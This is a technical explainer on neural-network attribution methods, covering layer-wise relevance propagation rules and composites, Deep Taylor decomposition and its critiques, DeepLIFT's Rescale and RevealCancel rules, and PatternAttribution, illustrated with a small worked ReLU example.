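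For a ReLU, the ratio is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, the same as the derivative. If a network has no other nonlinearities, the ε rule therefore gives gradient × input as ε approaches zero. The map (2, 3) in the first row of the table is the gradient (1, 3) times the input (2, 1). Sarpong and Commey state this equivalence for ReLU networks without biases, but it also holds with biases if the denominator includes them.

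*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) concludes from this equivalence that gradient × input needs no stabiliser because it contains no division, whereas an explicit ε is arbitrary and can distort the result where denominators are small. Applying the basic rule throughout a ReLU network therefore requires only gradient × input, with no separate LRP code. A large ε gives a different map, as in the (5/3, 5/3) example above.

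With other activation functions, the basic rule and gradient × input give different results. For a GELU, the ratio f(z)/z stays between 0 and 1. If GELUs replace the ReLUs in the running example, the output is about 4.67. The basic rule then gives (1.36, 3.31), which adds up to the output, while gradient × input gives (2.38, 2.86), which adds up to 5.24.

Sigmoid and softplus functions cause more trouble because they are not zero at z = 0. At z = 0.01 a sigmoid outputs about 0.5, so the ratio of output to input is about 50, whereas the derivative is 0.25. In experiments with these two functions, Ancona and colleagues found that the ε rule failed to produce meaningful maps and concentrated the attribution on a few features. They suspect that these large ratios are the cause.

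The other rules fit the same scheme if the weights change too. For the z+ rule without biases,

c_i = Σ_j w_ij⁺ · (f(z_j)/z_j⁺) · c_j.

At a ReLU neuron, the new ratio is the fraction of the positive input left after the negative input cancelled part of it. For h₁ it is 1/2, since a positive contribution of 2 produced an output of 1. The z+ rule and Guided Backprop both favour positive paths. The z+ rule clips negative weights and rescales what remains so that the total is correct, while Guided Backprop clips negative signals without rescaling.

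*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* puts this in matrix form. LRP multiplies one matrix of shares per layer, just as the chain rule does with matrices of partial derivatives. A rule conserves relevance if every column of its matrix adds up to 1. For the bottom layer under z+, the columns are (1, 0) for h₁, (2/3, 1/3) for h₂ and (0, 1) for h₃. Under the basic rule, the column for h₁ is (2, −1), which also adds up to 1. The z+ shares never exceed 1 in size, but the basic shares have no upper limit.

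### Why different layers get different rules

The size of these shares helps explain why using a single rule for the whole network often works poorly. When x₁ stays at 2 and x₂ rises from 1.99 to 2.01, h₁ switches off and h₃ switches on. The output barely changes, from 7.97 to 8.05, but under the basic rule the score of x₁ falls from 2 to −2. With z+ in the bottom layer, that score stays between 3.99 and 4.00, whichever of the two rules the top layer uses.

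Montavon and colleagues found the same contrast in a small network that computes the larger of two numbers, and in a digit classifier as they moved a handwritten 2 across the image. Gradient-based scores changed abruptly, while scores from their z+-based method changed smoothly. A deep network has many points where the gradient changes abruptly, so its gradients can vary like noise between similar inputs, an effect called gradient shattering.

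Using the z+ rule in every layer removes most of the noise, but it also removes the evidence against a class and makes the maps for different classes more alike. Kohlbrenner and colleagues compare two rules in VGG-16 on a photograph of a dog and a cat. The basic rule, used throughout the network, gives an intricate, noisy pattern, and the αβ rule with α = 1 gives a clean one, but each highlights much the same areas for "Bernese Mountain Dog" as for "Tiger Cat".

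A composite assigns different rules to different layers to avoid both problems. Early LRP studies used one rule throughout. By 2019 many researchers had settled on a pattern that Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe as follows:

- Dense layers near the output get the ε rule with a small ε, or the basic rule, which keeps evidence for and against the class apart.
- Convolutional layers get the αβ rule, usually with α = 1 or 2.
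- The first layer, and sometimes several layers above it, gets the flat rule or a special rule for pixel values.

The flat rule divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs, ignoring weights and activations. In a convolution, this spreads the relevance evenly over the small patch of the image that the neuron covers, which preserves its position. In a dense layer, every input would receive the same amount, giving (2.5, 2.5) in the running example. The number of layers that use the flat rule controls how coarse the map is. When Kohlbrenner and colleagues applied it to all convolution and pooling layers, the map lost fine details such as fur and showed only the general region of the animal.

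In code, a composite is a list of conditions and rules. Alber builds a common version this way:

```
if layer is dense:          use the ε rule
if layer is convolutional:  use the αβ rule with α = 1, β = 0
```

*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019) chooses rules by depth, with the basic rule in the upper layers, the ε rule in the middle and the γ rule in the lower layers. These rules must be assigned by a layer's position rather than its type alone, since the middle and lower layers of VGG-16 are both convolutional.

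Parameter values also vary in practice. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* explains classifiers for microscope images of tissue with the ε rule in the dense layer and the αβ rule in the convolutions. It sets ε to 1, which is far from the limit where the ε rule matches the basic rule, unless the scores are large. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports that the ε rule with a small ε worked well in convolutional networks for text, while composites worked well for images.

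### Evidence for a choice

Until 2019 the argument for composites was based on how the maps looked. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested it by computing a ratio, μ, for each image: the positive relevance inside the object's bounding box divided by the positive relevance in the whole image. A high μ is easier to reach when the box is large, so a second measure, μ_w, multiplies μ by the image's area divided by the box's area. If a box covers a quarter of the image and contains half of the positive relevance, μ is 0.5 and μ_w is 2. A map with the same positive score everywhere would have a μ of 0.25 and a μ_w of 1.

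The experiments used VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a smaller network on about 10,000 images from the Pascal VOC 2007 collection. Many Pascal images show several kinds of object, which gave about 15,000 image-class pairs. The experiments compared composites with the basic rule and the αβ rule, each applied uniformly, and with Guided Backprop. The composites located objects and distinguished between classes better than the uniform LRP rules did.

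These measures assume that the network relies on the object. To check this, Kohlbrenner and colleagues replaced either the object or its surroundings with an average colour, and the class score fell more when the object was replaced. This supports the assumption on average, but the assumption can fail for individual classes.

Alber computed a similar ratio to find ImageNet classes that VGG-16 recognises by their background. The class with the lowest ratio was "basketball". In several correctly classified photographs the relevance was not on the ball, and the network classified a basketball without a sports scene as a ping-pong ball. A low ratio for these images may reflect an accurate map of a network that depends on the scene, but the map would score poorly on a localisation test.

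Pixel flipping avoids this assumption. It removes the features with the highest relevance first and records how quickly the class score falls. Montavon and colleagues recommended it in 2017 for choosing among rules when the standard ones are unsatisfactory. The result depends on how the test removes a feature. A black patch, for example, can create an image unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason.

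Later comparisons have not found one rule that works best everywhere. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) found that LRP could locate objects better than every other method tested, but only with carefully chosen rules and parameters. The results also depended on the network's architecture and how the model was formulated.

*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) compared a new variant with the γ rule at γ = 0.25 and the αβ rule at α = 2, β = −1. The test measured the accuracy of VGG16 and VGG19 with different percentages of the most relevant pixels, and the new variant scored highest. The test ranked pixels by the absolute value of their relevance, so strong evidence against a class counted as evidence for it. This could particularly lower the αβ rule's score, since α = 2 creates large negative relevance values.

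In *Playing the Network Backward*, pixel-flipping tests favoured the ε rule on VGG-16 and the γ rule on ResNet-50, a deeper network with connections that skip layers. The paper also used these rules as its LRP benchmarks for localisation, where they scored 0.613 and 0.711. Its own method scored 0.685 and 0.719, a clear advantage on VGG-16 but a very small one on ResNet-50. On two other measures, methods based on class activation maps or on altered inputs did better than both LRP and the paper's method.

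The 2019 composite is therefore a reasonable starting point for networks similar to VGG-16, where most of the early evidence comes from. For a different architecture, the rules and their parameters need to be compared again on that network, preferably with pixel flipping as well as localisation.

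## Deep Taylor: deriving the rules from root points

Early users of LRP chose their rules mainly by heuristics, because conservation does not determine how a neuron should divide its relevance. Deep Taylor decomposition derives the rules from the Taylor expansion, a standard way of approximating a function from its value and slopes at another point. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) presented the method as a preprint, and a journal version followed in 2017. One result is the z+ rule, which LRP already contained as a special case of the αβ rule.

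### Expanding the output around a root point

For an input x and a reference point x̃, the first-order Taylor expansion is

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σ_i f_i(x̃)·(x_i − x̃_i) + remainder,

where f_i is the partial derivative with respect to x_i. Each term of the sum belongs to one input, so the method takes it as that input's relevance. A reference point with f(x̃) = 0 is called a root point. It makes the first term vanish, and if f is linear between the two points, the remainder vanishes as well. The relevances then add up to f(x).

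The root point is an input that lacks what the network detected. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a building, where the root point is the same photograph with the building blurred. A good root point lacks the object but otherwise differs little from the original input.

Near (2, 1), the output of the running example is x₁ + 3x₂, with slopes (1, 3). This function has many roots:

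| Root point | Difference from (2, 1) | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
| (1.5, −0.5), the nearest root | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 4.5) |
| (2, −2/3) | (0, 5/3) | (0, 5) |

All three expansions are exact, and the first gives gradient × input. The attribution therefore depends as much on the choice of root point as on the network's slopes.

In a large network, finding the nearest root takes a slow iterative search that may fail. In *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition*, the 2017 journal version, Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues add that the nearest root of a deep network often looks identical to the original image. The difference between the two then shows nothing recognisable.

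Sensitivity analysis avoids the search by expanding around a point a tiny step downhill from x. With a step of 0.01 times the gradient, the relevances in the example are 0.01 and 0.09, proportional to the squared derivatives. Because the point is not a root, the remaining 4.9 of the output stays in the first term of the expansion, and no input receives it.

### One root point per neuron

Deep Taylor applies the expansion to each neuron separately. It treats the neuron's relevance as a function of the neuron's inputs and expands this much simpler function around a root point chosen for that neuron.

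Take a ReLU neuron j with weighted sum z_j = Σ_i x_i·w_ij + b_j, and suppose that its relevance is R_j = c_j·ReLU(z_j), where c_j is a positive constant. For an active neuron, the derivation has four steps:

1. Choose a direction v and move from x to x̃ = x − t·v.
2. The weighted sum at x̃ is z_j − t·Σ_i v_i·w_ij. It reaches zero at t = z_j / Σ_i v_i·w_ij, which gives the root point.
3. While the neuron is active, the derivative of R_j with respect to x_i is c_j·w_ij. Multiplying it by the distance moved, t·v_i, gives the relevance of input i.
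4. Since c_j·z_j = R_j, this relevance equals R_j·(v_i·w_ij / Σ_k v_k·w_kj).

Neither the factor c_j nor the bias appears in the shares. The shares add up to 1 for every direction with a nonzero denominator, so each such direction gives a rule that conserves relevance. An inactive neuron has no relevance to redistribute.

To choose a direction, Montavon and colleagues look at which values the neuron's inputs can take, because the root point should itself be a possible input. They derive three main rules:

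| Rule | Possible inputs | Direction v_i | Numerator of the share, v_i·w_ij |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | Any real number | w_ij | w_ij² |
| z+ | Zero or above | x_i if w_ij > 0, otherwise 0 | x_i·w_ij⁺ |
| Bounded (z^B) | From l_i to u_i, with l_i ≤ 0 ≤ u_i | x_i − l_i if w_ij > 0, x_i − u_i if w_ij < 0 | x_i·w_ij − l_i·w_ij⁺ − u_i·w_ij⁻ |

The w² rule uses the nearest root, which lies in the direction of the weights. The z+ rule shrinks the inputs with positive weights towards zero and leaves the others unchanged, so no input becomes negative. The bounded rule moves pixels with positive weights towards their darkest allowed value and pixels with negative weights towards their brightest.

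None of these numerators can be negative. Montavon and colleagues want a map to be consistent, meaning both conservative and positive. A positive map contains no evidence against the class, so the method assumes there is none. Consistency alone does not determine the map because, as they point out, dividing the output equally among all pixels is consistent, and so is giving all of it to the first pixel.

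The basic LRP rule, without the bias in its denominator, also comes from a root point, with the search direction v = x, towards the origin. The rule is conservative but not positive, because the products x_i·w_ij can be negative.

### The running example

At the top layer, the hidden values are (1, 3, 0) and the weights are (−1, 2, 3). The z+ rule leaves h₁ at 1, because its weight is negative, and lowers h₂ until the output reaches zero at h₂ = 0.5. The root point is therefore (1, 0.5, 0). Only h₂ has moved, so it receives the whole output, 2·(3 − 0.5) = 5.

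The constant for h₂ is its relevance divided by its activation, c₂ = 5/3. Both inputs enter h₂ with weight 1, so the derivation multiplies the distance to the root by 5/3 for each input:

| Rule in the bottom layer | Root point for h₂ | Map for (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| z+ | (0, 0) | (10/3, 5/3) |
| w² | (0.5, −0.5) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Bounded, with inputs from −1 to 3 | (0.2, −0.2) | (3, 2) |

If the inputs cannot be negative, neither the w² root nor the root in the last row is a possible input. If they can be negative, the z+ root is still possible, but the z+ rule no longer guarantees a positive map or a reachable root for every neuron.

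Lowering the lower bound from 0 to −1 changes the map from (10/3, 5/3) to (3, 2), and lowering it further moves the map toward (2.5, 2.5). When the bounds are very wide and equally far from zero, the pixel values barely affect the shares, which approach |w_ij| / Σ_k |w_kj|. These shares match the w² rule here only because the two weights have the same size.

### Treating relevance as activation times a constant

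The derivation assumed that R_j = c_j·a_j, where a_j is the neuron's activation and c_j is positive and constant near the input. This is true of the output neuron, with c = 1. One layer below, the factor is c_i, the number that the four-step z+ computation multiplies by the neuron's activation. It is never negative, but it depends on the activations. In their 2017 review, Montavon and colleagues argue that it is nearly constant because a single activation influences it only through two nested sums, which dilute the effect. The same argument applies to the next layer down. The journal paper acknowledges that a neuron's relevance can also depend on relevances in higher layers, which provide the context for deciding whether its activation matters.

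In the preprint, Montavon and colleagues also tested an alternative to the constant-factor approximation, a small extra model trained to predict relevance from the activations below it. On a digit-recognition network with two nonlinear layers, the two methods gave maps of similar quality. The approximation also conserved relevance exactly and was "training-free", so they used it for large networks.

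In the running example the approximation is poor. Since h₂ receives the whole output, its relevance near this input is x₁ + 3x₂, and its factor is

c₂ = (x₁ + 3x₂) / (x₁ + x₂).

Raising x₂ from 1 to 1.1 changes the factor only from 1.67 to 1.71, but h₂ multiplies this change, so it has a large effect on the slopes. The true slopes of the relevance are (1, 3), while the constant factor gives (5/3, 5/3). Expanding around (0, 0) with the true slopes gives the gradient × input map, (2, 3), while Deep Taylor gives (10/3, 5/3). The two maps differ only because Deep Taylor holds c₂ constant. A network with three hidden units has almost none of the dilution that the review relies on, so the error may be smaller in a wide network. Holding the factor constant is accurate only if its rate of change, multiplied by the activation, is small compared with the factor itself. For x₂ in the example, this product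 is 3·(4/9) = 4/3, against a factor of 5/3.

### Conditions for applying the rules

The derivation turns the choice of rule into a question about a layer's inputs. For an image classifier with ReLUs, the composite is:

```
if layer reads the pixels:  use the bounded rule
otherwise:                  use the z+ rule
```

If the network's inputs are unbounded real numbers, the w² rule replaces the bounded rule. As with other composites that depend on a layer's position, the layer's type is not enough to choose the rule, and the software must identify which layers receive the network's input. The bounded rule also requires the input's range after preprocessing, which was −0.5 to 1.5 in the preprint's digit experiments. Wrong bounds still produce a conservative map, so checking the map's total does not reveal them.

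For the z+ rule, *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* requires a negative bias as well as a ReLU neuron with positive inputs. With a bias of +1, h₂ is still 1 when both inputs are zero, so there is no root among the non-negative inputs. The formula then uses the point (−2/3, −1/3), past the origin, and still divides all the relevance between the inputs.

For trained networks with positive biases, Montavon and colleagues treat each one as an extra neuron and add its value to the denominator. In the example with a bias of +1, the output is 7 and the z+ rule passes all of it to h₂. The two inputs then receive 3.5 and 1.75, and the bias receives the remaining 1.75. Published z+ code differs on whether to include the bias in the denominator, but in this framework that depends on the bias's sign.

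In Deep Taylor, a pooling layer passes relevance to its inputs in proportion to their activations, while the original LRP paper gives all of a max-pooling layer's relevance to its largest input. The preprint skips normalisation layers in the backward pass.

The explained output must also be positive. The derivation writes relevance as a positive factor times a ReLU activation, and that product cannot equal the running example's output of −2.5 at x = (2, −1.5), so the derivation does not support the map that the z+ rule returns there. A user can reverse the signs of the output weights and explain −y instead. The output is then 2.5, and the rule assigns all of it to h₁, the unit that lowered the original output. Software that offers Deep Taylor should check the sign of the explained score before the backward pass.

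### Tests on images

Montavon and colleagues first tested the rules on images of two handwritten digits side by side. They trained a network with one layer of 400 hidden units to output 100 if one digit was between 0 and 3 and the other, a distractor, was between 4 and 9. The network was to output 0 if neither digit was between 0 and 3.

All the methods put most of the relevance on the correct digit. Sensitivity analysis also marked the empty border of the image, and an expansion around the nearest root of the whole network left much of the output unattributed. The w² rule gave blurred maps that aligned poorly with the digit. The bounded rule's maps were also blurred, but they covered the digit and followed its shape. As the theory predicts, both rules conserved relevance and produced no negative scores.

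The preprint then applied the bounded rule to the first layer of two ImageNet classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogleNet, and z+ to their remaining layers. The maps covered whole objects and looked similar for the two networks. LRP maps made with fixed parameters varied more between networks, but they were sharper and put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues did not know why LRP did better in these respects. The comparison was visual and covered few photographs, so it is better evidence that Deep Taylor needs little tuning than that its scores are correct.

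### Fixed root points lead back to the gradient

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, examined the theory in its general form, before the constant-factor approximation. They proved that if each layer's root point stays fixed when the layer's input changes slightly, the relevance of a ReLU network's input is

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃),

where ∇f is the gradient and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. With a root at zero and no relevance there, this is gradient × input.

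The running example shows how a fixed root brings back the gradient. If the top-layer root stays at (1, 0.5, 0), the relevance of h₁ is −(h₁ − 1) and that of h₂ is 2(h₂ − 0.5). At this input they equal 0 and 5, as before. But the next expansion uses their slopes, which are −1 and 2, so h₁ still contributes even though its relevance is 0. Multiplying each slope by the corresponding first-layer weights and adding the results gives −1·(1, −1) + 2·(1, 1) = (1, 3), the gradient of the whole network.

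The proposition shows that the theory allows gradient × input as one of its solutions. The z+ rule is still not equivalent to gradient × input, because its root moves with the input. Near this input, the top-layer root is (h₁, h₁/2, 0), which changes with h₁. Sixt and Landgraf argue that a fixed root in each linear region, where the network's gradient is constant, would be a sensible choice, since one root search could cover the whole region.

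Montavon and colleagues introduced Deep Taylor partly to avoid the instability of gradients. In their review, they defend the method on the grounds that z+ maps change smoothly where gradient-based maps jump. This smoothness is a good reason to prefer the z+ rule when similar inputs should have similar maps, but it does not follow from the Taylor expansion.

### Moving root points leave the map open

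When root points depend on the input, the relevance passed to lower layers depends on each root's position and on how that position changes with the input. The theory restricts only the position. For h₂, the relevance is 2(h₂ − r), where r is the root's second coordinate and equals 0.5 at this input. Suppose r = 0.5 + k(h₂ − 3) nearby. The relevance at h₂ = 3 is 5 for every k, but its slope is 2(1 − k), which can be any number. The next layer down multiplies this slope by its own distance to a root, so the choice of k can change the map arbitrarily.

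Sixt and Landgraf prove the general version and conclude that the theory can justify any explanation. Requiring the output at the root to stay zero does not solve the problem, because it fixes the sum of the hidden units' slopes but not the individual slopes. Different units can also have different roots in the next layer.

Deep Taylor's published rules remove this freedom by prescribing a direction for each type of input, but the criteria for choosing a root do not always lead to one rule. The journal paper recommends a root close to the data point, and the preprint's z-rules keep the root within the possible inputs. For h₁ at (2, 1), with weights 1 and −1, the z+ root is (1, 1) and the w² root is (1.5, 1.5). Both roots are non-negative, but the w² root is nearer to the data point. Both rules conserve relevance and keep it positive, but z+ gives all of the unit's relevance to x₁, while w²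 divides it equally between x₁ and x₂.

Sixt and Landgraf make the same objection in general terms, and note that later guidance on LRP is to choose rules by the properties of the layers and by what people find understandable. Comparisons of composites show that this can work well, but the evidence for a rule then comes from those comparisons. PatternAttribution instead learns the direction from data.

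### Root points outside the linear region

A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only while the gradient stays the same between the input and the root. Sixt and Landgraf proved that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the region where the root may lie. A layer's root must still be in the same linear region of the remaining network as the layer's actual input. The number of these linear regions can grow exponentially with depth, so they can be very small.

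The w² root in the running example violates this requirement if the output neuron has its own ReLU, which keeps the output non-negative as the theory requires. On the path from (2, 1) to (0.5, −0.5), the output falls to zero at (0.75, −0.25). Beyond that point, both the gradient and the factor c₂, which the derivation treats as a constant 5/3, are zero. The path to the z+ root at (0, 0) stays within one region until its end.

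To see how often this happens, Sixt and Landgraf built an untrained network with three layers, ten inputs and ten units per hidden layer. They gave it random weights and non-positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1, they explicitly computed the root points under four rules: the basic rule, the γ rule with γ = 1, w² and z+. They then checked whether the network had the same gradient at each root point as at the original input.

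No rule passed for all of its root points. For one rule, only 38.70% of the roots had the same gradient as the input. A root should remove what is being explained and so change the network's output, but 13.85% of that rule's roots gave exactly the same output as the input. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to share a region, so the proportion of roots in the input's region could be lower than 38.70%.

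Using an untrained network is reasonable here because one counterexample refutes a general guarantee, but this test does not provide an estimate for trained image classifiers. The published pseudocode also differs from the derivation, because it calculates the step t from the neuron's relevance instead of its weighted sum. In the running example, h₂ has a weighted sum of 3 and a relevance of 5, so the pseudocode would move the z+ root from (0, 0) to (−4/3, −2/3).

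The attributions are the same either way, so the close agreement Sixt and Landgraf found with Captum's implementation would not reveal the difference. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, its percentages do not apply to the root points the theory prescribes. The proof and the w² example do not depend on this detail.

Sixt and Landgraf also argue, contrary to the preprint, that the origin is not a valid root when the bias is negative, because the neuron is already inactive there and its slope is zero. This matters less for the individual rules, which use the nearest root on a segment. For h₂ with a bias of −1, the z+ root is (2/3, 1/3), the point where the neuron switches off, and the derivation can use the slope from the active side.

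Smooth activation functions such as softplus have no linear regions, so a root could lie anywhere. But the remainder in the Taylor expansion no longer vanishes. Sixt and Landgraf show that a network with n layers leads to derivatives of order n, and nobody knows how these long chains of derivatives behave. The derivation therefore gives no direct support for using the rules in networks with GELUs.

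### Maps that do not depend on the answer

The theory's weak constraints matter more because its standard rule, z+, does not always give informative maps. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found that Deep Taylor maps, like those of several other methods, do not depend on the parameters of later layers, because long chains of z+ steps converge to a fixed pattern. Arras, Osman and Samek later reported that the z+ rule located the relevant objects very well in a visual question-answering benchmark, and suggested that the problem might mainly affect very deep networks.

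Sixt and Landgraf repeated the setup with a network that answers questions about scenes of simple objects with 93.47% accuracy. They compared 1,000 maps for the correct answer with maps for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another shape, and with maps for a different question. The maps looked the same when the answer changed, but the highlighted regions moved when the question changed.

The network's design explains how a map can localise well on this benchmark and still be insensitive to the final layers. The network combines every pair of positions in an 8 × 8 grid of image features with a numerical summary of the question, so the question affects the activations in the forward pass. The z+ rule uses those activations. A map can therefore highlight the object the question is about without showing why the network chose one answer over another.

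Composites reduce the problem by using the basic or ε rule in the dense layers. Sixt and Landgraf accept that the maps then change with the class, but note that the change is limited if all the convolutions still use z+. If the last convolution produces an 8 × 8 grid, the dense layers can change how much relevance enters each of the 64 positions, but the pattern below each position stays nearly fixed. Such a map can show which part of an image supports a class, but its fine detail is much weaker evidence.

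## DeepLIFT and PatternAttribution: mappings that need extra data

LRP and Deep Taylor compute a layer's mapping from its weights and its activations for the input being explained. DeepLIFT also needs the activations for a second input. PatternNet and PatternAttribution need statistics collected beforehand from training data.

### Differences from a reference

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) present DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. The method explains the difference between an output and its value at a reference input. The user chooses a reference that represents a neutral case, such as an all-black image for handwritten digits. A forward pass on the reference gives every neuron a reference activation, and Δ stands for a neuron's actual value minus its reference value. The inputs' contributions must add up to Δy, the change in the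 explained output.

DeepLIFT propagates multipliers, which are contributions divided by Δ, the difference from the reference value. Multipliers work like derivatives over a finite change and follow the same chain rule. For a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight. For an activation function, the Rescale rule uses Δoutput/Δinput, the slope of the straight line from the reference point to the actual point. If Δinput is close to zero, the rule uses the gradient instead. At the input layer, each feature's contribution is its multiplier times its Δ.

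Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT partly for saturated networks. Take y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), which rises with x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At (1, 1) the gradient is zero, and setting either input to zero leaves y at 1, so both the gradient and occlusion give each input a score of zero. With (0, 0) as the reference, the ReLU's input changes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The multiplier is the change in output divided by the change in input, −1/−2 = 1/2. Each input rises by 1 and has weight −1 into the ReLU, which has weight −1 into y, so each contributes 1 × (−1) × 1/2 × (−1) = 1/2, and the two contributions add up to the rise in y from 0 to 1.

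In the running example, a reference of (0, 0) gives (2, 3), the same map as gradient × input and the basic LRP rule. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, extend this equivalence too broadly, to every activation function with f(0) = 0. With GELUs, Rescale matches the basic LRP rule but not gradient × input. Biases also break the match with LRP, because they cancel in the differences and Rescale therefore assigns them no contribution.

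A reference of (0, 1) gives a different result:

| Hidden unit | Weighted sum, reference → actual | Value, reference → actual | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | −1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1/2 |
| h₂ | 1 → 3 | 1 → 3 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1 → −1 | 1 → 0 | 1/2 |

The multiplier for x₁ is 1·½·(−1) + 1·1·2 + (−1)·½·3 = 0, so x₁ contributes zero, as in the occlusion test. The output is 5 at both points. The gradient at h₃ is zero, but DeepLIFT still passes a value through h₃ because the unit was active at the reference.

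The choice of reference therefore helps determine what the attribution measures. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend choosing it by asking what the user wants to measure differences against, and sometimes averaging over several references. For DNA sequences, they got sensible results using shuffled copies of the sequence being explained as references.

### RevealCancel

The Rescale rule applies one multiplier to everything that enters an activation function, even when the inputs cancel each other. For example, the smaller of two numbers is min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (5, 3) with a zero reference, Rescale attributes the entire output of 3 to x₂ and nothing to x₁, although the output depends on both numbers.

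Shrikumar and colleagues' second rule, RevealCancel, splits the change in the weighted sum into its positive part P and its negative part N. It then averages the effect of adding P before N and after N. For an activation function f and a reference sum z₀, the effect of the positive part is

Δ⁺ = ½[f(z₀ + P) − f(z₀)] + ½[f(z₀ + P + N) − f(z₀ + N)].

Swapping P and N gives Δ⁻. In the example, P = 5 and N = −3, so Δ⁺ = 3.5 and Δ⁻ = −1.5. Therefore x₁ contributes 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, and x₂ also contributes 1.5.

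In the running example with a zero reference, RevealCancel gives (1, 4), the exact Shapley values. They match because every hidden unit whose inputs cancel has only one positive and one negative input. In a larger layer, the rule treats all the positive inputs as one group and only approximates the Shapley values.

A drawback of RevealCancel is that it can pass contributions through a unit whose output doesn't change. In the example, h₃ is zero at both the reference and the actual input, yet RevealCancel passes −1.5 to x₁ and +1.5 to x₂ through it, while Rescale passes nothing. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that such contributions may be noise if the unit's input is below its threshold only because the pattern it detects is absent.

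### The 2017 tests of DeepLIFT

The first test used a digit classifier with 99.2% accuracy. For each of 1,000 images, Shrikumar and colleagues erased up to 157 pixels, 20% of the image, to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6. They chose the pixels whose scores most favoured the original digit over the target. RevealCancel shifted the classifier towards the target more than Rescale, the other propagation methods and Integrated Gradients did. The test suits DeepLIFT because the erased pixels take the same value as its black reference.

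The second test used artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters, into which the researchers had inserted short motifs that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. A network had to detect GATA1 motifs, TAL1 motifs, and sequences with both. Guided Backprop × input gave TAL1 motifs positive scores for the GATA1 output, where they were irrelevant. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and Rescale sometimes gave strong TAL1 matches a score of zero or less for the output that required both motifs. RevealCancel made neither error, but its scores were noisy when it was applied throughout the network. Using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the dense layer gave the cleanest scores.

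### Pairing two sets of activations

A DeepLIFT backend must keep each activation and its reference value until the backward pass. Captum puts the inputs and the reference inputs into one batch, runs the network once, and splits the activations in half during the backward pass. PyHealth, a library for medical models, first runs the network on the reference input, stores the activations through hooks, and pairs them with the activations from a second run on the actual input.

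Some operations also need new rules. In max-pooling, the largest value may be in one position for the input and in another for the reference. Captum assigns the whole change to the position that held the larger of the two maxima, while innsight, an R package, can treat the layer as average pooling instead. When a network multiplies two activations that both differ from their references, Captum averages each activation's contribution over the two orders in which they could change. If a product a·b goes from 1·1 to 3·2, a contributes 3 and b contributes 2 to the rise of 5.

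Any nonlinear operation without a rule falls back to its gradient. DeepLIFT, unlike Guided Backprop, makes this detectable because the contributions would no longer add up to Δy. In the running example with reference (0, 1), using plain gradients at the ReLUs would give x₁ a contribution of 2, although Δy is 0.

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial from a library for DNA models, demonstrates the check on a network with a custom output layer that multiplies scores by their softmax probabilities. Without a rule for this layer, the totals were off by 0.66 to 1.40. Registering the whole layer as nonlinear caused an error, because the Rescale code needs as many outputs as inputs. The solution was to put the multiplication in a layer of its own and leave the final sum outside, which reduced the errors to about one ten-millionth.

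As with conservation in LRP, a correct total does not prove that the division is right. Each softmax probability depends on all the scores, but the registered rule treats each product as a function of one score. The check can also report errors for correct attributions, because Captum runs it after any custom processing of the scores. In the tutorial, these errors were between 2.3 and 3.8.

DeepLIFT is still available, though many implementations are incomplete. According to its documentation, Captum's *DeepLift* supports only the Rescale rule, with RevealCancel planned for later releases, while innsight supports both. The original DeepLIFT code targets Keras 2.2.4 and TensorFlow 1.14.0, which are long out of date, and refers users to other implementations.

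### Learning what the signal looks like

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, argue that an explanation method should at least work for a linear model. Their example has two inputs, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal the model should predict and d is a distractor that varies independently of s. The weights (1, −1) solve the task exactly, since y = x₁ − x₂ = s.

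The input x₂ contains no information about the signal. The model uses it only to remove the distractor from x₁, yet its weight is as large as that of x₁, which makes the two inputs look equally important. If x₂ were 2d, the weights would have to be (1, −½), although the signal would still be in x₁ alone. For a linear model, the gradient, Deconvnet and Guided Backprop all return the weights, so their maps change with the distractor.

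To find the signal, Kindermans and colleagues compute a pattern for each neuron, which measures how each input varies with the neuron's output:

a = cov(x, y) / var(y).

In the example, cov(x₁, y) = cov(s + d, s) = var(s) and cov(x₂, y) = cov(d, s) = 0. Since var(y) is also var(s), the pattern is (1, 0).

PatternNet and PatternAttribution both use these patterns in an otherwise ordinary gradient pass, which starts from the output's value. Where the ordinary pass multiplies by the weight w, PatternNet multiplies by a and PatternAttribution by w·a. PatternNet estimates the signal in the units of the input, and PatternAttribution estimates how much each part of the signal adds to the output. With s = 2 and d = 3, the input is (5, 3) and both methods give (2, 0), whereas gradient × input gives (5, −3). The two methods give different results if x₁ = 2s + d and the weights are (½, −½). The pattern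 is then (2, 0), so PatternNet gives (4, 0), the signal present in the input, and PatternAttribution gives (2, 0), which adds up to the output.

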